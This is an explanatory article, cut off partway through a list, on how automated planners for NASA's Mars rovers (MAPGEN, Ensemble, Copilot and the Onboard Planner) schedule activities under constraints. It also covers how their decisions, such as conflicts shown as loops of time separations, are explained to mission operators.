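# Explaining automated planner decisions to spacecraft mission operators

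## What operators ask of an automated planner

An automated planner chooses a spacecraft's activities, sets their times, or does both. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes planning software as using a model of actions, states and resources to produce plans that achieve what people intend within the spacecraft's safety and resource limits. A scheduler is a planner that mainly sets times for activities it is given. An activity is a unit of spacecraft work, such as a drive or an observation, with a duration, resource needs and constraints.

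Operators are the members of the ground team who build, check or approve the plan, or assess its results, including scientists when they do this work. Explaining a planner's decisions means giving operators enough of the reasons behind a schedule to approve it, correct it and account for it afterwards.

The two main cases come from NASA's Mars rovers. Operators of Spirit and Opportunity, the twin Mars Exploration Rovers that landed in January 2004, planned with a ground tool called MAPGEN. Operators of Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, have used a ground scheduler called Copilot from the start. Since October 2023 they have also relied on the Onboard Planner, a scheduler aboard the rover.

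### One planning cycle

Operators send commands to a Mars rover in batches, often covering one sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours 40 minutes) at a time. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the cycle the Mars Exploration Rover team followed. The team first used the downlink, the data received from the rover, to work out the rover's condition and surroundings. The scientists then settled their objectives for the next sol and requested observations. They had only rough figures for the energy and time available, so the mission encouraged them to request more than the rover could do so that the final plan would leave little unused.

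On this mission, a person called the Tactical Activity Planner then had to cut the list. They merged the science requests with engineering work, such as a test of how a particular heater warms up, and used MAPGEN to build a detailed timed plan. The plan had to obey the flight rules, which specify how to operate the rover and its instruments safely. The Tactical Activity Planner presented it at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and, ideally, accepted it with minor changes. Engineers turned the approved plan into sequences of low-level commands, validated and packaged them, and sent them to the rover, a step called the uplink.

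Perseverance's cycle has the same outline, with more of the work done in advance. *COCPIT* (Deliz, Connell and colleagues), a paper on the mission's shared planning tool, describes a look-ahead plan that covers the next three to five sols. Each day the team takes one or more sols from the start of this plan and adapts them to the latest data. Even after a perfect sol, the team has to pick science targets from new images and settle the route of the next drive. Specialists in each subsystem often edit the plan at the same time for the first half of the shift, and then a senior user can lock it. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020 Robotic Operations* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports hundreds or thousands of commands on nearly every sol from the robotics teams alone.

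### What a plan has to satisfy

*Simple Planner on Mars2020*, a talk by Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) on Perseverance's ground software, includes a plan small enough to follow by hand. Its three activities are remote science, a drive, and imaging after the drive. The plan is subject to all the main types of constraint.

- **Time windows.** The remote science has a window from 11:30 to 13:30 and an expected duration of 53 minutes. If the whole observation has to fit inside the window, it can start no later than 12:37.
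- **Ordering.** The drive must start after the remote science, and the imaging after the drive. Operators can also make one activity depend on the success of another, so that the rover takes post-drive images only if the drive worked.
- **Exclusive resources.** Two activities that need the same device cannot overlap. Other pairs are incompatible too: the drive cannot run during a UHF pass, a radio session with an orbiter overhead.
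- **Heating.** The remote science needs a warm mast and warm cameras, and the drive needs warm mobility hardware. The scheduler adds a preheat before the activity and maintenance heating during it. In the colder hours the preheat takes longer and uses more energy.
- **Energy.** The battery must stay above a minimum charge, and the total power draw below a maximum.

Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) point out in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* that Perseverance's power source runs constantly but produces less power than the computer uses just by being awake. The battery therefore recharges only while the rover sleeps, and the scheduler has to place naps and wake-ups as well as science. If the preheat for a drive does not fit, the drive does not fit either, so an activity can be missing because of something that no operator put in the plan.

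Constraints that look harmless individually can also combine to exclude an activity. Deliz and colleagues give a case that fits the small plan. The team needs the post-drive images to plan the next sol, so the images must reach Earth on the mission's decisional pass, the radio session whose data arrive before the next planning shift begins. If the drive is too long, the imaging no longer fits between the drive and that pass. The operators could shorten the drive, trim the remote science so that the drive starts sooner, or give up the images, and the choice depends on what the science team wants most that day.

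### Who sets the times, and who answers for them

In traditional operations, people on the ground set the time of every command in advance. Connell and colleagues also show their three activities as a master sequence, which is a list of commands with clock times. The rover wakes at 11:42:03, starts the remote science at 11:54:30, the drive at 13:12:34 and the imaging at 15:19:50, and shuts down at 15:59:12. The rover cannot change these times on Mars, so the planners leave room for an overrun. They expect the remote science to take 53 minutes but schedule its cleanup commands 71 minutes after it starts. If the science takes exactly as long as expected, the rover waits about 25 minutes for its drive. These waits add up. Agrawal and colleagues cite data from the earlier Curiosity rover, whose activities took on average 28 per cent less time than predicted.

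A fixed sequence is wasteful but easy to explain, because the people who built the schedule by hand chose the time of each activity and can give their reasons.

When the planner runs on the ground, software proposes the times and people see the result before uplink. How much is left to the software can vary widely. Early in Perseverance's mission, operators set an exact time for each high-level block of activities, and Copilot checked those times and added the heating and wake-ups. Later, they gave Copilot time windows and more freedom. In both cases operators can inspect and change the schedule, but they may have to defend a placement made by someone else's algorithm, as the person in the Tactical Activity Planner role had to do in the approval meeting.

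The scheduler aboard the rover works from a file of activities and constraints, sets the times itself and revises them during the sol. Deliz and colleagues note that people then cannot intervene in the final schedule before the rover executes it. By 25 September 2025, the Onboard Planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols, with 10,688 scheduling cycles, or about 16 per sol (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*).

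Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, describe this kind of autonomy as a transfer of some command authority from the ground to the spacecraft. People on Earth remain accountable. Verma and colleagues list five operations teams that report to the mission's managers. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, a talk on how the mission introduced the new system, Waldram (2025) says the developers told scientists that the software may adjust the times of their activities, but that scientists still control when those activities may happen. An operator who approves such a plan is approving a set of constraints and every schedule they permit. The team simulates the most likely schedule before uplink, but the rover may follow a different one.

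### The hours available

The Mars Exploration Rover team had 19.5 hours for ground operations in each cycle during the main mission. Perseverance's team works much faster. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), another talk in the series at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), gives an average of under 6 hours for plans that cover a single sol. Waldram, speaking eight days later, gave an average of 6.5 hours that was not limited to single-sol plans. Multi-sol plans may account for the difference.

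The drop from 19.5 hours to about 6 overstates the change. The first figure is all the time available on the ground, while the second is the length of one planning shift, and Perseverance's look-ahead plan moves part of the work out of that shift. Hazelrig and colleagues offer a closer comparison. At landing, the Mars Exploration Rovers and Curiosity each used two teams in succession, for 16 hours in all. Compared with those 16 hours, the time has still fallen by more than half.

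Operators have much to do in a shift besides puzzling over the schedule. When Perseverance landed, the mission had automated the checking of only about 60 of its roughly 800 flight rules. Spending ten minutes on each of six oddly placed activities would take an hour of a six-hour shift. The Tactical Activity Planners of 2004 had far longer, but Bresina and colleagues still thought it impractical to present them with an explanation that listed every constraint involved.

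Delays could also have led the Perseverance mission to abandon its onboard scheduler. Hazelrig and colleagues reproduce the mission's written criteria for going back to fixed sequences. The team would reassess if several single-sol plans in a row kept taking 8 to 8.5 hours. Time lost to confusion would therefore have counted against the scheduler, however good its schedules were.

### The questions

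Operators' questions arise at different points in the cycle and need different kinds of answer. The small plan can illustrate all of them.

| Question | In the three-activity plan | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why is it here? | Why does the drive start at 13:12 and not at noon? | The constraints or preferences behind that time |
| Why did it move? | Why is the imaging half an hour later than in the last draft? | The edit that caused the shift, and how it led there |
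| Why did the planner drop it? | Why does the schedule have no imaging? | The constraints that cannot all hold together |
| What must I change? | How much shorter must the drive be for the imaging to fit? | A change within the operator's power, and its cost |
| What will happen tomorrow? | When will the drive start if the science ends early? | A forecast, with its range of error |
| What happened yesterday? | Did the rover take the images, and why at that hour? | A record of what ran, with the reasons |

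The demand for the third and fourth is the best documented. Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations the clearest lesson of their mission, and they particularly emphasize explanations of why the planner could not do something. They also wanted the system to answer trade-off questions, mostly about what to change. Examples include what would have to come out of the plan to give the arm more time or let the rover drive farther, and which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole did not.

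According to Agrawal and colleagues, a missing activity is harder to account for than a misplaced one because the timeline gives no clue to the cause. When a scheduler puts an activity somewhere absurd, an operator can usually work out from the timeline which constraint someone forgot to enter. In the version of the system they describe, every submitted activity was also mandatory, so any omission needed an explanation. The mission later added optional activities, which the rover runs only if it has resources to spare, and omitting those may be normal.

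Operators find it harder to answer questions about what the spacecraft will do and what it did when the scheduler runs onboard. Castano and colleagues observe that with a fixed sequence, operators can predict the spacecraft's state quite accurately and check the downlink against the prediction. With onboard scheduling, a small difference in temperature or battery charge can lead to a very different but still correct schedule for the sol. Operators then need to find out what ran and why it ran when it did.

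It helps to distinguish displays, explanations and forecasts. A display shows the schedule, such as a drive at 13:12 and imaging at 15:19. An explanation gives the reasons for a decision, for instance that the drive waits for the remote science to finish. A forecast gives a result for conditions that have not yet occurred. Connell and colleagues make a related distinction in their design goals for Perseverance's ground software, between visibility into how the tools translate a plan for the flight software, reasonable predictability of what the rover will do, and analysis of what it did. Even a good timeline may not show why an activity is absent, and a simulation can forecast tomorrow's start times to the second without explaining them.

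### Liking an explanation, understanding it, and predicting the planner

Suppose a tool explains why the imaging dropped out of the plan. Saying the explanation worked could mean at least three things, and people can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

Satisfaction is the operator's opinion of the explanation, such as whether it was clear or worth the time. Understanding is the ability to use the explanation. An operator who understands it can name the constraints that kept the imaging out of the plan and propose a change that would let it in. Prediction concerns cases that the explanation did not cover. A prediction test measures how good an operator's mental model of the planner is, meaning their understanding of how it decides. Operators forecast the planner's output for plans they have not seen, and the tester scores the forecasts against what the planner produces.

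An operator can have any one of these without the others. In Waldram's account of how Perseverance's team came to trust the new system, operators grew used to constraints, developers validated the ground model, and the mission gained energy and time, until the verdict was "this thing works and it's better than what we had". The team was satisfied with the planner, largely because of its results, but the account doesn't show how well anyone could have predicted the next schedule.

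Operators can also get better at predicting the planner's decisions without much explanation. Hazelrig and colleagues recommend training users to accept that nine times out of ten their activities will start at the earliest time they have allowed. An operator can use that rule to forecast many start times without knowing anything about the algorithm.

An evaluator is most likely to be misled when people understand an explanation correctly but overgeneralize from it. For example, an operator who is told that a two-hour drive left no time for imaging might conclude that two-hour drives always rule out imaging. On a warmer sol, the preheat is shorter, so the drive can start sooner and the imaging may fit. The operator could rate the original explanation highly and repeat it accurately, and the mistake would appear only when someone asked the operator to predict the plan for the warmer sol.

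## Building a plan the operator can defend: MAPGEN

MAPGEN stands for Mixed-initiative Activity Plan GENerator. In mixed-initiative planning, a person and the software both make and change decisions in one shared plan. The developers considered the more traditional design, where the operator loads the goals, pushes a button and waits for a complete plan. They ruled it out partly because the Tactical Activity Planner had to understand the plan, defend it at the approval meeting and sign off on its validity. Bresina and colleagues report that in early user tests, operators found plans built entirely by the software too difficult to analyse in the time they had.

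The developers also doubted that they could encode everything that made one plan better than another. Scientists had preferences about when to observe and what to cut when the requests did not all fit. A good plan also needed a sensible profile of resource use over the sol, and engineers had to be able to turn it into command sequences fairly easily. A person therefore had to make these judgements during planning.

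### A plan editor joined to a constraint engine

The mission required the developers to build on APGEN, a plan editor that JPL already used for several spacecraft. APGEN holds a set of activities, each at a specific time, and simulates the plan to calculate its use of resources. It can flag problems in the result, but it can't help fix them because it stores no constraints between activities.

MAPGEN's automated reasoning came from EUROPA, a planning framework developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. EUROPA represents the start, end and duration of each activity as variables and links them with constraints. For example, a camera heater that runs for 25 minutes from 8:00 has a start *s*, an end *e* and a duration *d*, with *e* = *s* + *d*, *d* = 25 minutes and *s* = 8:00. If an operator removes the constraint *s* = 8:00, the heater can start at other times, but it must still run for 25 minutes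 and satisfy any constraints that link it to other activities.

When every constraint limits either a single time or the difference between two times, the constraints form a simple temporal network. EUROPA can quickly calculate the earliest and latest possible value of each time in such a network, and every value in between belongs to at least one valid schedule. MAPGEN's underlying plan was therefore a set of schedules, which Bresina and colleagues call a flexible plan. The operator saw one of these schedules on the timeline.

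MAPGEN kept the APGEN and EUROPA databases separate and synchronised them, so a change could start in either. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues illustrate the benefit in *MAPGEN* with a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. In an editor that only checks constraints, the operator can schedule the picture for any time and gets a warning if it falls outside that window. With MAPGEN's active enforcement, the operator could not drag the picture past 10:30.

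The constraints came from several sources. The rover model supplied flight rules and the breakdown of each activity into smaller parts. Scientists' intentions for the sol came through a separate tool, the Constraint Editor. Scientists might require a particular drive to finish by 13:30, or several measurements of atmospheric opacity to be at least 30 minutes apart.

The planner also added its own constraints. A flight rule that forbids moving the arm while the rover drives permits either order, arm first or drive first, but a simple temporal network can't express that choice. The planner therefore picked an order and recorded it as a constraint. These "expedient constraints", as Bresina and colleagues call them, restricted later changes just as a scientist's constraint did, although nobody on the team had asked for them.

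### From the hopper to a full plan

The hopper held requested activities that were not yet in the plan. Operators could move activities between the hopper and the plan. They had asked for a range of automation for this, known as adjustable automation, from a command that planned everything to one that placed a single activity near a chosen time.

*Plan all* was the most automatic option. The software searched for a plan that achieved as much science as possible, backtracking when necessary to undo an earlier placement and make room for a later activity. An exhaustive search would have taken too long, so each activity had a limit on search effort that depended on its priority. If the search exceeded that limit, the software rejected the activity and moved on. Ai-Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this made the search faster but incomplete. An activity left in the hopper might have been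 impossible to fit, or the search might have stopped too early to find its place, and an operator defending the plan would need to know which.

According to Bresina and colleagues, *Plan all* produced plans with a near-optimal number of science observations, which was the standard it was built for, but the Tactical Activity Planners rarely used it. The plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting. They were also often worse than necessary on preferences and other criteria that the model and the priorities did not include.

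Better explanations could have helped with the first problem but not much with the second. Suppose a scientist asked why a spectrometer reading was scheduled for 10:00 when noon would give better data. If nobody had entered the preference for noon into the planner, even an accurate explanation would only confirm that the preference was missing.

Operators more often used *plan selected goals*. They picked a set of requests from the hopper, and the software inserted them into the existing plan so that all the constraints held. Repeating this until the hopper was nearly empty gave a result similar to *plan all*. Operators found this incremental approach more intuitive, in part because they could adjust and understand each intermediate plan. It also gave them a complete plan at almost any moment, which is useful when an uplink deadline is approaching.

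*Place selected goals* gave operators even more control. The operator chose an approximate time for a single activity, and the software looked for a valid plan that placed the activity as close to that time as possible.

Once an activity was in the plan, the operator could drag it along the timeline. In a *constrained move*, the software kept the activity within its permitted range and then shifted dependent activities as needed. The planner's ordering choices still applied, so dragging an arm activity towards a later drive would push the drive later. To put the arm activity after the drive, the operator used a *super-move*, which relaxed the ordering choices until the move was complete.

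### Keeping the new plan close to the old one

This way of working depends on the operator still recognising the plan after each step. If the software rearranged the whole sol to fit in one more image, the operator would have to relearn the plan. MAPGEN therefore kept a reference schedule, a record of where each activity had been, and was designed to depart from it as little as possible.

After a change, the software calculated the range of start times that the constraints now allowed for each activity. It then fixed the times one by one:

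1. If an activity's reference time is within its allowed range, keep that time.
2. If not, use the nearest end of the range.
3. Recalculate the ranges of the remaining activities and go on to the next.

The three activities from the previous section show the effect, here with rounder numbers. Remote science takes 60 minutes and can start at 11:30 or later. The drive takes two hours and must follow the science. Imaging takes 30 minutes, must follow the drive, and has to finish by 16:00. The operator drags the start of the remote science from 11:30 to 12:00.

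| Activity | Old start | Allowed after the move | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote science | 11:30 | Set by the operator | 12:00 |
| Drive | 12:45 | 13:00 to 13:30 | 13:00 |
| Imaging | 15:15 | 15:00 to 15:30 | 15:15 |

The science now ends at 13:00, so the drive can't keep its old time. The software moves it to the nearest allowed time, 15 minutes later. The drive then ends at 15:00, and the imaging can stay where it was. If the software had delayed everything by half an hour, the imaging would have run until 16:15 and missed its deadline.

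MAPGEN continually updated the reference schedule as the plan changed, so the result depended on the plan's history. If the operator now moves the science back to 11:30, the drive stays at 13:00, because 13:00 has become its reference time and is still allowed. Someone who sees only the finished plan can't tell why the rover sits idle for half an hour before driving, but the operator who made the two moves might remember.

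Fixing times one after another is fast, but it does not guarantee the smallest total change. Suppose two images must each start at least an hour after a calibration, and the reference schedule has all three at 12:00. If the software fixes the calibration first, both images move to 13:00. If it fixes an image first, only the calibration moves, to 11:00. The reference schedule can contain conflicts like this because it does not have to satisfy the constraints. Operators could use it to sketch a plan by giving rough times to activities in the hopper and asking the software to complete the plan.

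When two activities could not overlap, the planner likewise preferred the order that stayed closer to the reference schedule. The developers expected operators to find this order intuitive.

### What an operator learns by building the plan

This approach is based on the idea that people understand a plan they have built in small steps. An operator who adds an image and sees the drive slip by 15 minutes can tell the approval meeting why the drive is late without needing a separate explanation from the planner.

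The best evidence for this comes from comparing it with *plan all*. The two methods led to similar plans, but operators found the one they had built in stages easier to understand. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from the developers' own observations, and they report no test of what operators could explain after using each method. Building in stages also let operators correct for preferences missing from the model, so they may have favoured it partly because it gave them better plans.

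Building a plan also teaches only the person who builds it. The scientists at the approval meeting had not watched the plan take shape, so they depended on the Tactical Activity Planner's account of it. Even the builder may see what moved without seeing why. In the example above, an operator who tries to drag the remote science to 13:00 will find that it stops at 12:30, because a later start would leave too little time for the science, the drive and the imaging before the imaging's 16:00 deadline. With three activities, the operator can work this out. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006), a paper on the tools that followed MAPGEN, describes how disconcerting it can be when activities jump around for no apparent reason, even if the software is correcting a violation. Keeping changes small reduces the problem but doesn't remove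 it.

Working in stages had another drawback, because the ordering choices from one step could block an insertion several steps later. Suppose the plan contains a two-hour drive and a one-hour calibration of an instrument on the arm. They can go in either order but can't overlap, and neither can start before 11:30. The planner puts the calibration first, so the drive runs from 12:30 to 14:30. Later, the scientists ask for a half-hour image from the new location, which must start by 14:00 for the light. The insertion fails because the drive can't finish before 14:30. The image would still fit into the sol if the drive went first, since the drive would end at 13:30, the image would follow it, and the calibration could start at 14:00.

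Bresina and colleagues report that this kind of conflict was common. When MAPGEN inserted an activity, it first enforced that activity's constraints, which were often inconsistent with ordering choices the planner had already made. Those choices often concerned small parts of larger activities, a level of detail the operator wasn't thinking about. The operator could have reversed the order with a super-move, but only after realising that an arbitrary choice was in the way. Although the method made it easier to explain what was in a plan, it could also obscure why an activity had been left out.

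### The developers' list of shortcomings

In 2005, the developers said their clearest lesson was the need for better explanations. Their examples were an activity that the software could not insert at a particular time and one that the operator could not drag past a limit. They thought that explaining why would have greatly helped in training and daily operations.

MAPGEN already had an explanation facility. When constraints conflicted, it could display a minimal nogood, a set of constraints that cannot all hold, where removing any one of them ends the conflict. The Tactical Activity Planners found this useful when editing constraints. During plan construction, however, only the developers used it, to debug the software. This was probably because a nogood at that stage could contain hundreds of constraints, many of them the planner's own ordering choices. An operator would recognise the constraints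 that the scientists had entered that day, but not a chain of arbitrary orderings running through much of the sol.

The second major shortcoming was that operators could state requirements but had few ways to state preferences. They could use the reference schedule to express preferred start times, but only to a limited extent. A scientist could require three atmospheric images to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing. Operators could get closer to what they wanted by repeatedly tightening and loosening the requirements, but this took too much time. *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences* (Bresina, Khatib and McGann, 2006) followed up with an empirical study of ways to optimise preferences without an exhaustive search, because the software still had to respond quickly.

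Preferences also affect how well a plan can be defended. If the planner is given noon as the best time for a reading but schedules it at 10:00, it can report the competing demand that caused the change. If it is told only that the reading must fall between 10:00 and 15:00, every time in that window is equally good, and it has no further reason to report for choosing 10:00.

Several other items on the list concern control. Operators wanted to be able to stop the software from changing part of a plan, such as a stretch of the sol or a group of activities. They also wanted answers about trade-offs and a way to express preferences about the whole plan, such as ending the sol with the battery well above its minimum charge.

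Operators sometimes wanted to work temporarily with a plan that violated a constraint. MAPGEN did not allow this because EUROPA could not complete its calculations on such a plan. The developers designed a way to switch individual constraints off and on again, but never had the chance to implement it.

### From MAPGEN to the Plan Advisor

MAPGEN remained the planning interface for most of the Mars Exploration Rover mission, according to Hazelrig and colleagues. By 2006 the team had used it and its companion tools to produce nearly two thousand plans. NASA Ames and JPL developed a shared software platform called Ensemble for the next missions, Phoenix (a lander that reached Mars in 2008) and Curiosity. The Ensemble developers combined feedback from the operators with what specialists in human-computer interaction had learned from watching the Mars Exploration Rover team at work for 90 days.

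The main change was to make the planner advisory. Aghevli and colleagues describe a design in which the operator has almost complete control over where activities go in the plan. The planner checks the plan in the background, lists any violations and tries to explain the cause of each. It changes the plan only when the operator selects "Fix Violations". It then calculates new times and may remove activities whose violations it can't otherwise repair. The display marks every activity that moved and shows the change, and the operator can undo all the changes.

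MAPGEN actively enforced constraints, which was an advance on APGEN, which could only flag a problem after the operator had created it. Like APGEN, the new design let operators break a constraint, but it used a constraint engine to warn them. Operators could still use constrained moves, but they could also build a temporarily invalid plan and repair it. The developers thought this would leave operators with a plan they understood and could explain.

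Phoenix used a limited version of this approach. The mission at first left EUROPA out because of a tight budget and schedule and the perceived risk of automated planning. The version it eventually used had no model of the spacecraft. It worked from activity names, start and end times, and the constraints between them, which was enough to find timing conflicts and suggest repairs. The NASA account *Ensemble planning tool used by Phoenix science team* describes an operator who added an observation that the robotic arm team had requested, positioned it and checked it against the resource model within seconds. He later used the predicted temperatures to choose its final time himself, so he knew the reason for the choice.

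Bresina and Morris (2007) write in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that lessons from MAPGEN influenced the design of MSLICE, Curiosity's planning tool. In a 2025 talk, Hazelrig and colleagues describe MSLICE's Plan Advisor component as a response to feedback from the Mars Exploration Rover mission.

*Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)*, by Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy, gives the fullest description of the Plan Advisor. SPIFe was the part of Ensemble that handled timelines and constraints, and Curiosity's mission was adopting it when they wrote. The Plan Advisor usually updates its list of violations after every edit. The operator can pick common fixes from a menu, or call on an external planner when a repair needs a longer search. The timeline can also highlight the activities that cause a violation.

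The operator can also waive a violation and enter a reason, which the software saves with the plan. Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy note that operators sometimes waive a violation as a one-time exception, but more often because the model or the constraints contain an error or omission. In those cases, the warning follows correctly from the software's rules but is wrong about the rover. Operators can judge whether a constraint applies only if they can see which one failed. The saved reason also helps with accountability, because a colleague can later find out why the team approved a plan that broke a rule.

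The Plan Advisor met some of the requests from 2005, especially those to work with invalid plans and to control what the software changes. It did less to explain the planner's choices. "Fix Violations" can rearrange several activities at once, and highlighting them shows the operator what moved but not why the planner chose that repair over another. For the most part, the new tools reduced the need for such explanations by leaving fewer decisions to the planner. Hazelrig and colleagues list the Plan Advisor among the constraint-based features that Curiosity's operators still use, but only occasionally.

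Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, considered this approach successful but argued that letting people place activities while software enforces constraints addresses only a small part of the planning problem and leaves much of the power of automated planning unused. He wanted scientists to be able to consult a planner much earlier, while they were still working out their goals, and to compare substantially different plans. They would need the software to explain these plans because they had not built them. Smith found the research literature on explaining plans "surprisingly sparse", seven years after the MAPGEN developers had called for better explanations.

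## Explaining why an activity cannot be added to a plan

Bresina and Morris, two of MAPGEN's developers, soon followed up their team's call for better explanations with *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (2006). It covers the case where an operator tries to add an activity that conflicts with the plan. Their software explains the conflict in two sentences and suggests a repair. The method relies on the fact that every conflict in a simple temporal network is a loop of minimum separations that add up to more time than the plan has.

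### A conflict is a loop of separations

*Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) defines a simple temporal network as a set of time points, such as the start or end of an activity, with limits on the time between pairs of them. Each limit is a single interval. If point *B* must come at least *a* and at most *b* minutes after point *A*, then *a* ≤ *B* − *A* ≤ *b*. One point, the origin, marks time zero, so a limit on a point's clock time is a limit on its time from the origin.

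A maximum separation between two time points can be rewritten as a minimum separation in the opposite direction. For example, if a radio pass starts at most 300 minutes after the origin, the origin comes at least −300 minutes after the pass starts. The whole network can therefore be drawn as arrows between time points, each labelled with a minimum separation.

Suppose an operator wants to add a panorama to a plan, with all times in minutes from the plan's start:

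1. A camera calibration ends no sooner than 120.
2. The panorama can't start until the calibration ends.
3. The panorama lasts 150.
4. At least 40 must pass between the end of the panorama and the radio pass.
5. The radio pass starts no later than 300.

These constraints form a loop from the origin through the calibration, the panorama and the pass, and back to the origin. Its lower bounds add up to 10 (120 + 0 + 150 + 40 − 300).

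In any schedule, the separations around a loop add up to zero, because the loop ends where it began. These five constraints require a total of at least 10 minutes, which is 10 minutes more than the plan allows, so no schedule can satisfy them all. The five constraints are a minimal nogood, since removing any one of them breaks the loop.

Conversely, if no loop has a positive sum, a schedule exists. One such schedule gives each time point the largest total of lower bounds along any route to it from the origin. Going around a loop never increases that total, so a largest total exists. The resulting times satisfy every constraint and are the earliest possible. Dechter and colleagues, who credit the result to earlier work, state it with upper bounds, so that a conflict is a loop with a negative sum. Bresina and Morris prefer lower bounds because most of the constraints in their conflicts were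 naturally minimums, and because a positive sum is easy to interpret as a shortage of time.

Software can extract a nogood from a simple temporal network in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the network grows. For constraint problems in general, the task is NP-hard, and no known method stays fast on large cases.

The operator can also use the loop to find changes that would make the panorama fit. The operator could end the calibration at 110, shorten the panorama to 140, cut the gap to 30, or have the pass start at 310. A combination of smaller changes would also work if they add up to 10 minutes. Some of these changes may be outside the operator's control, since the pass depends on when an orbiter is overhead. Letting the panorama start before the calibration ends would also help, because removing that ordering constraint breaks the loop, even though the constraint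 adds nothing to the sum.

A less disruptive repair may be possible if the calibration can end earlier. Suppose it takes 60 minutes and ends no sooner than 120 only because the planner put a 60-minute heater test before it. The test can't overlap the calibration or the panorama, but it doesn't have to come first. If the calibration goes first, it ends at 60, the panorama runs from 60 to 210, and the heater test runs from 210 to 270, so everything fits before the pass. An operator who sees only "the calibration ends no sooner than 120" would have no reason to try this order.

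### Why operators couldn't use the raw conflicts

MAPGEN's constraint engine already found loops of this kind. In the Constraint Editor, where the team entered the scientists' constraints, the raw loop was short enough to read. It contained only constraints that people had asked for, and these constraints applied to whole activities. The editor displayed one conflict at a time. After the operator resolved it, the editor displayed another if the constraints were still inconsistent.

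The loops from plan building, which only the developers used, were much longer, partly because of how MAPGEN modelled activities. The duration of a large activity depended on its parts, so a loop that passed through one instrument reading included every arm movement, switch-on and switch-off within it. Rules against overlap lengthened the loops further, because the planner enforced them through several levels of smaller goals, each with its own constraints.

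Several conflicts can prevent an activity from being added to a plan, and the first one the software finds may not be the easiest to understand or resolve. Bresina and colleagues considered searching for the clearest conflict, or for a constraint shared by several conflicts, so that changing it would resolve them all. Either approach needs a list of the conflicts, and the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

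### From 49 constraints to 9

Bresina and Morris first label each constraint in the loop by its source. *Science* constraints come from the scientists, and *expansion* constraints come from the model's breakdown of activities into parts. A *pin* fixes an activity at a time the operator chose. *Planner* constraints are ordering choices the software made itself. The method then merges neighbouring constraints that have the same source, which leaves the sum of the loop unchanged.

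A real case from the Mars Exploration Rovers illustrates this. The operator wanted to add a long reading with the alpha particle X-ray spectrometer (APXS), an instrument on the rover's arm. The plan already contained another APXS reading, followed by one with the Mössbauer spectrometer, which is also on the arm. The scientists' constraints required the new reading to come before both.

The resulting conflict had 49 constraints in the mission's original model. Bresina and Morris had also built a simplified model that left out much of the detail engineers needed only for writing command sequences. In that model, the same conflict had 30 constraints, which merging reduced to 9, so the short result is partly due to the simpler model. Bresina and Morris report that merging typically reduced conflicts in the original model by a factor of nearly ten.

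The nine constraints are listed below, with times counted from the start of the plan. The paper gives no unit, but the values are consistent with seconds.

| From | To | Minimum separation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Start of plan | 0 | Pin |
| Start of plan | Start of new APXS reading | 0 | Science |
| Start of new APXS reading | Its end | 31,159 | Expansion |
| End of new APXS reading | Start of existing APXS reading | 0 | Science |
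| Start of existing APXS reading | Its end | 29,440 | Expansion |
| End of existing APXS reading | Start of Mössbauer reading | 0 | Science |
| Start of Mössbauer reading | End of its switch-on | 220 | Expansion |
| End of Mössbauer switch-on | Start of radio pass | 420 | Planner |
| Start of radio pass | Origin | −44,874 | Pin |

The sum is 16,365 seconds, or about 4 hours 33 minutes. The chain of activities needs just over 17 hours before the radio pass, and the plan allows about 12 and a half hours.

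The cause was an ordering choice. Switching on the Mössbauer spectrometer takes two minutes and can't overlap the radio pass, and the planner had put it before the pass. This caused no problem until the operator tried to add the new reading. Both APXS readings, each with eight hours of data collection, then had to fit before the pass as well.

### A "no room" explanation

Even nine constraints are hard to absorb quickly, so the software splits the loop into two shorter chains. The first explains how far apart the points just before and just after the new activity need to be. The second explains why the existing plan keeps them closer together.

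In the spectrometer case, those points are the start of the plan and the start of the existing APXS reading. According to the first half of the message, the existing reading had to start at least 31,159 seconds (about 8 hours 39 minutes) into the plan, because the new reading had to come first. According to the second half, the existing reading could start no later than 14,794 seconds (about 4 hours 7 minutes) into the plan, because of the planner's decision to put the Mössbauer switch-on before the pass, "together with science constraints or pins".

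Bresina and Morris deliberately explain some constraints in more detail than others. The first half of the message spells out the constraints that come with the new activity, since the operator is working on those. Of the constraints already in the plan, the message spells out only the planner's ordering choices, because MAPGEN's interface did not show them. Bresina and Morris expected operators to have the other constraints in mind already.

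The same account works for conflicts that look different on a timeline, including some where activities may overlap. Suppose a new 20-minute activity can start no earlier than 30 minutes before a drive ends, and an image must wait until the new activity finishes. The image can then start as early as 10 minutes before the drive ends, so the room needed is −10 minutes. If the existing plan forces the image to start at least 15 minutes before the drive ends, the available room is −15 minutes, and the plan is 5 minutes short. A loop can also run backwards through an activity when the activity's maximum duration matters, although Bresina and Morris found this rare in the rover plans.

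### Recommending a repair

The recommendations are meant to reverse the planner's ordering choices without changing the scientists' constraints. MAPGEN had no command for deleting an ordering choice, so Bresina and Morris built their advice from commands that operators did have. One of these unplanned an activity, which returned it to the hopper and removed its ordering constraints.

Unplanning had a side effect. If the planner had ordered a heater test, a calibration and a drive, and the operator took out the calibration, MAPGEN added a new constraint to keep the test before the drive. The new constraint could block the insertion again. The method therefore unplans enough activities that no two of those left in the loop are forbidden to overlap. It chooses them in three steps:

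1. List every pair of planned activities in the loop that can't overlap.
2. Replace any part of an activity with the whole activity, because operators can't unplan only a part.
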